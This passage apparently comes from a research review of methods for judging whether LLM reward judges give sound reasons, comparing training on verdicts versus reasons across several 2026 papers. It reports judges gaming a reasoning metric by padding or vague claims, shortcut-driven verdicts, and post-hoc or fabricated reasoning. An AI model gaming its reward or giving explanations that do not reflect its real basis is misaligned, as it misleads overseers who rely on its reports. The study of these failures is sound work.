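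The other six judges are also closely related. They are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and two versions of each that the researchers trained, one on verdicts alone and one on verdicts and reasons. Judges of the second kind earned a reward only if their verdict was right and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, approved their reasons.

| Judge | Faulty reasons, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 58.1 |
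| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on reasons produced the best policy at both sizes, about two points better than training on verdicts alone. However, training the 14B judge on verdicts made its reasons clearly worse without harming the policy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that faulty reasons directly cause the policy to get worse.

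The best policy scored slightly lower than the untuned one on all five benchmarks of math, science, code and precise instruction following. Its whole improvement came from three tests of general conversation, where the graders are language models that may share some of the judge's preferences.

Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges' reasons. When the researchers tested Gemini itself as a judge, it had the lowest rate of faulty reasons on every benchmark, at 1.6% to 5.6%, but it was grading its own answers. It also agreed with only 62.7% of the human votes in PPE, so for more than a third of those pairs it had to write a reference explanation for a choice it would not have made. The researchers checked its grading against human annotators on 53 cases and found an F1 score of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). All 53 were verdicts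 by one judge on HelpSteer3, where the references draw on human comments.

### Matching reasons point by point

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on reasons given by people. GPT-5 split the reviewers' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points, three to seven per pair. It kept specific criticisms, such as a missing product name, and dropped general impressions. The judge being tested lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict. A language model then matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1.

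Each reason can match only one human point, so a judge can't get full marks with a single broad remark. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers:

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $H_k$ is the number of human points for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching.

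In one pair, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The reviewers noted that the losing answer left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that the winning answer left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 found three of these four points, for a score of 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose the same winner but scored zero. It praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

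Across 19 language models, rationale consistency generally rose with accuracy. However, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro had clearly higher rationale consistency than Claude 3.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, despite similar accuracy. Rationale consistency was almost 50% lower for o3-mini than for o3.

Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. This looks much worse than the low rates of faulty reasons in *R-Align*, which also uses HelpSteer3, largely because the two metrics are defined differently. *R-Align* checks whether a judge named the decisive factors, while rationale consistency also penalizes every minor complaint the judge left out. A second human reviewer might also score below 100% by listing different but valid points, and without a human baseline we can't know how far 40% is from a person's score.

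The measure is fairly stable. Two different matching models gave almost identical scores ($R^2$ = 0.98), though this doesn't show that people would match the points the same way. The measure also ranked the judges similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with other annotators (Spearman correlation of 0.85).

### Training judges on their reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that multiplies two parts. The first scores the verdict as 1 or 0. The second rises as the judge finds more of the human points and places them higher in its list. When the researchers left out the first part, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

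The table compares two versions of a judge based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench contains hard knowledge and reasoning questions. The last two rows show how a policy scored after tuning with each judge. Before tuning, the policy scored 12.6% and 41.1%.

| | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
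| RM-Bench accuracy | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Policy on Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Policy on Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The confidence intervals overlap for hard prompts but not for creative writing. Training on reasons therefore seems to have helped the policy, but the comparison has only one policy per judge. The judge trained on reasons was also more accurate, so the experiment can't show that good reasons matter beyond their effect on accuracy.

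Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Under this training, a model gets no extra reward for checking details if an easier cue leads to the same verdict. Training on both verdicts and reasons raised rationale consistency to 0.37.

Two papers from November 2026, which share a first author, found that training a judge on verdicts made its verdicts more accurate but its reasons worse. In *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the differences between the answers and marks which ones matter. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.5% to 75.1% but doubled the rate of faulty reasons, from 10.8% to 22.5%. Training on reasons as well lowered that rate to 4.6%. *Making Evaluation Explicit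 Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model, which did not see the final verdict, to check each of the judge's criteria. Training on verdicts raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the judge's accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

This decline is the best-supported finding about judges' reasons, though the evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen3 judges tested on HelpSteer3. The evidence that better reasons lead to better tuned policies is weaker. In both November papers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tuned by DPO with the paper's own judge scored slightly higher than when tuned with rival reward models, averaging 48.7 and 48.8 on two chat benchmarks against 47.1 for the best rival. Neither paper reports a policy tuned with its own verdict-only judge, which would have isolated the effect of better reasons.

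A judge can also learn to game a measure of its reasons. When *RightDiff* removed a limit on how many claims counted toward the reward, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, which gave it more chances to match a reference point. When *RightDiff* removed one-to-one matching, the judge wrote vague statements that covered several reference points at once. *EnGRICH* (2026), which also uses the human comments in HelpSteer3, makes a useful distinction between points that a critique misses and points that it contradicts.

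### Whether the written reasons produce the verdict

All these measures evaluate text, which may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to judge pairs of near-identical summaries. They added labels that falsely attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The judges often rewrote their explanations even when the labels left their verdict unchanged. When the researchers then revealed the true labels, judges that had given a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases.

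Judges that first had to write down evidence, and couldn't edit it later, changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. Writing reasons first may make a verdict more stable, although these judges also called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels. The experiment covered only summaries, and its results come without confidence intervals.

A model that gives its reasons first may still not base its verdict on them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a simple probe can read a language model's final answer from its internal state before the model starts to reason. When the researchers pushed that state toward a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it.

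However, an experiment in *IRPM* (2026) found that a generative reward model's critiques were generally faithful and agreed closely with its final judgments. But a judge that picks a winner and then defends it would also produce critiques that agree with its verdicts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the model received. If so, a judge may also leave out a factor that decided its verdict, and *R-Align* would count its reasons as faulty.

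Fidelity could predict tuning results even if the written reasons had no influence on the verdicts. A model that can name the decisive difference between two answers may simply be a more capable judge, and so more reliable on the unfamiliar answers a policy produces during training. Researchers could test the explanation in *R-Align* by checking whether policies learn to overuse the features their judge praised.

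### Judges that give no reasons

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* examines whether a judge should write reasons at all by comparing judges that reason first with judges that output only a verdict, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size. The researchers then used both kinds for online DPO, in which the judge labels new pairs of the policy's answers throughout training. The verdict-only judges led to better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, with peak ratings 126 Elo points higher on average.

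This result depends on a simulated true reward for creative writing, which came from a model that also outputs only verdicts. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of answers from the two kinds of policy, it showed no clear preference, choosing the verdict-only policy's answer 42 times. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The reasoning judges were rewarded only for correct verdicts, which made reasons worse in the other studies. Judges trained on their reasons might have done better.

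Spurious correctness and rationale consistency don't apply to judges that write no reasons or to ordinary reward models that output only a score, so they can't settle whether a reward model prefers an answer for the right reasons.
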